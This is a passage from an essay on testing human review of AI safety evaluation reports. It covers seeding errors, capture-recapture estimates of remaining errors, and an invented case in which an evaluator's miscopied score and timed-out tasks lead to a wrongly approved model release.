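Comparing two review processes requires even more errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 65% in the share of errors found, a developer would need about 170 chances to find an error under each process. This assumes that the results are independent, but each reviewer's results will tend to be correlated because some reviewers are more careful than others. With ten errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the number required rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 320. That means 32 reviewers for each process, which is probably more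 than one developer can spare. Several developers could use the same test reports and pool their results.

An overall detection rate can hide the fact that reviewers miss one kind of error more often than another. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* (Caster, Massey and Wright, 2000) describes studies of confirmations, in which auditors ask a client's customers to confirm what they owe. The researchers seeded equal numbers of overstatements and understatements, but the confirmations revealed more of the overstatements. Safety reviewers could have a similar bias if they check alarming results more carefully than reassuring ones. If they found 8 of 10 errors that made a model look too dangerous but only 2 of 10 that made it look too safe, the overall rate would be 50%. A developer should therefore report the two rates separately, along with the rates for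 mechanical and conceptual errors and the number of false alarms.

Caster and colleagues also warn that the errors auditors detect may not resemble those they miss. Seeded errors have the same problem, because their writer can include only mistakes he or she knows how to make.

The safest test uses an old report about a model whose release decision the developer has already made. A coordinator who takes no part in the review plants errors in a copy, marks every page as a test version and keeps a list of the errors. Nobody uses the copy to make a decision. But reviewers will know it is a test, so the result will probably make the review look better than it is.

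Reviewers would behave more naturally with a live report, but the developer would then have to make sure no seeded error affected the decision. The coordinator could keep a clean master copy and give decision-makers access only to that. Once the reviewers had submitted their notes, the coordinator would show them every seeded error and give them the clean version, so they could reread the affected parts and revise their views. A second person would compare the master with the preparer's original file before anyone could sign.

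As an extra precaution, every error planted in a live report should make the model look more dangerous than it is, so that a missed error would delay a release rather than permit one. Errors that make a model look safer should be used only in tests on old reports. Live tests produce results slowly. A developer that writes four major reports a year and plants two errors in each would need two and a half years to plant 20.

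### Estimating how many errors remain

Seeded errors measure how well reviewers perform. To estimate how many real errors are left in one report, a developer can compare what two reviewers found separately. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and later catching some more. If many animals in the second catch have marks, the population is probably small. In software inspection, each inspector's list of defects serves as a catch.

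For example, reviewer A finds 12 errors, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 errors are on both lists. B found 6 of A's 12 errors, or half. If B is just as good at finding the errors that A missed, B's 10 errors are about half of the total, so the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain.

El-Emam and Laitenberger prefer Chapman's formula, which corrects for a bias in small samples. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19.4. The margin of error is about 6, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 16, which would mean the reviewers have found everything, to 25.

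Both formulas assume that an error A misses is no harder for B to find than any other. If the reviewers share blind spots, the estimate is too low. For example, the report might contain 30 errors, 10 of which neither reviewer has the training to notice. Of the other 20, A finds 60% and B finds 50%, independently of each other. A then finds 12 errors, B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, as before. The estimate is still 20, because errors that neither reviewer can see don't affect any of the three counts. The developer would think that 4 errors remain when there are actually 14.

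The estimate also depends on how the reviewers work. It will be too low if B reads A's notes first, because their lists will overlap more. Dividing the report between them reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. False alarms usually raise it too, because two reviewers seldom report the same one. A developer should have both reviewers read the whole report separately, and remove false alarms before calculating the estimate.

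In practice, the estimate tends to be too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that software inspections don't fully meet, and propose a correction based on experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that it substantially underestimated the number of defects. So although two inspectors may find nearly as many defects as four, two may be too few to estimate how many defects remain.

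El-Emam and Laitenberger are more positive about using two inspectors, because they asked the easier question of whether the estimate leads to the right decision about reinspecting a document, even if the number is wrong. They simulated 1,000 inspections of documents with 30 defects for each of 48 combinations of inspector skill and defect difficulty. Chapman's formula led to the right decision relatively often, and did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

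One of their examples shows how a wrong estimate can lead to the right decision. The inspectors find 20 of 30 defects, but the method puts the total at 24, so they think they have found 83% of the defects when they have found 67%. If the organisation's target is 57%, the document is still right to pass, because both figures are above the target.

When reviewers share blind spots, the same rule can pass a report that should fail. In the example with 30 errors, the reviewers think they have found 16 of 20, or 80%, but they have found 16 of 30, or 53%, which is below the 57% target. Since the method usually errs towards passing, a developer should order another review when the error estimate is high, but not treat a low estimate as proof that the report is sound.

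*A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* points out that few studies had compared the predicted number of remaining defects with the actual number. Seeded errors can help to check the method this way, because the developer knows how many it planted. If it planted 20, and the overlap between its reviewers' lists implies only 14, the method's estimate is 30% too low for errors of that kind.

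### One report under two processes

This example and its numbers are invented. An AI developer wants to know whether a new model can break into computer systems without help. Lena, a respected evaluator, gives the model 120 tasks with a limit of one hour each. Company rules require stronger safeguards before release if a model solves at least 20% of the tasks.

The test log records 21 solved tasks, but Lena types 12 into her report. This is a mechanical error. Of the 99 tasks the model failed, 30 ended when the hour ran out while it was still making progress. Lena counts these as evidence that the model can't do them, which is a conceptual error. She reports a score of 10% and concludes that the model is below the threshold. Correcting only the mechanical error would raise the score to 17.5%, still below the threshold.

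Under the plain process, Lena's team lead receives the report on the afternoon before the planned release. Lena's name and conclusion are on the first page, and the executive who will decide has already told the team she expects a low score. The lead checks that 12 divided by 120 is 10%, asks Lena to describe the model's tools more clearly, and signs. A security expert on the company's safety committee reads a two-page summary and assumes the lead has checked the figures. He opens a note asking whether an hour was long enough, and closes it when Lena replies that an hour is the usual limit. The executive sees a score of 10% and no open notes, and approves the release.

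Under the redesigned process, the lead and the security expert work separately. Each gets the whole file, without Lena's name or conclusion, and eight reserved hours to read it. The lead compares the report with the log, finds the miscopied figure and writes that the model is probably just below the threshold. The expert misses the error, but writes that the test can't settle the question because the model ran out of time on 30 tasks. His note stays open until Lena has rerun those tasks with a limit of eight hours. The model then solves 15 of them, which brings its score to 36 out of 120, or 30%.

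The executive, who hasn't told anyone what she expects, reads the reviewers' first views, their notes and the new result, then orders stronger safeguards. The extra runs delay her decision by three days. If the model had solved none of the 30 tasks, the delay would have been the same, and it shouldn't count against the expert in their appraisal.

The redesigned process won't always work this well. The table gives invented chances that each person finds each error and that Lena then corrects it. It assumes that the three people miss errors independently of one another.

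| Chance (all invented) | Mechanical, plain | Conceptual, plain | Mechanical, redesigned | Conceptual, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team lead finds the error | 50% | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Security expert finds it | 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Executive finds it | 0% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| At least one of them finds it | 55% | 47% | 72% | 67% |
| Lena corrects it once someone finds it | 60% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
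| Someone finds it and Lena corrects it | 33% | 28% | 65% | 60% |

With these invented numbers, the redesigned process raises the chance of correcting the conceptual error from 28% to 60%. Better follow-up alone would raise it to 42%, and better detection alone to 40%. With both, the company would still release the model without needed safeguards in 40% of cases. This would happen more often if the lead and the expert shared a blind spot.

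A developer could replace the invented numbers with measured ones by planting errors like Lena's in old reports and randomly assigning reviewers to one process or the other. If the redesigned process did better, the developer could drop one change at a time, starting with the most expensive, to see which changes are necessary.
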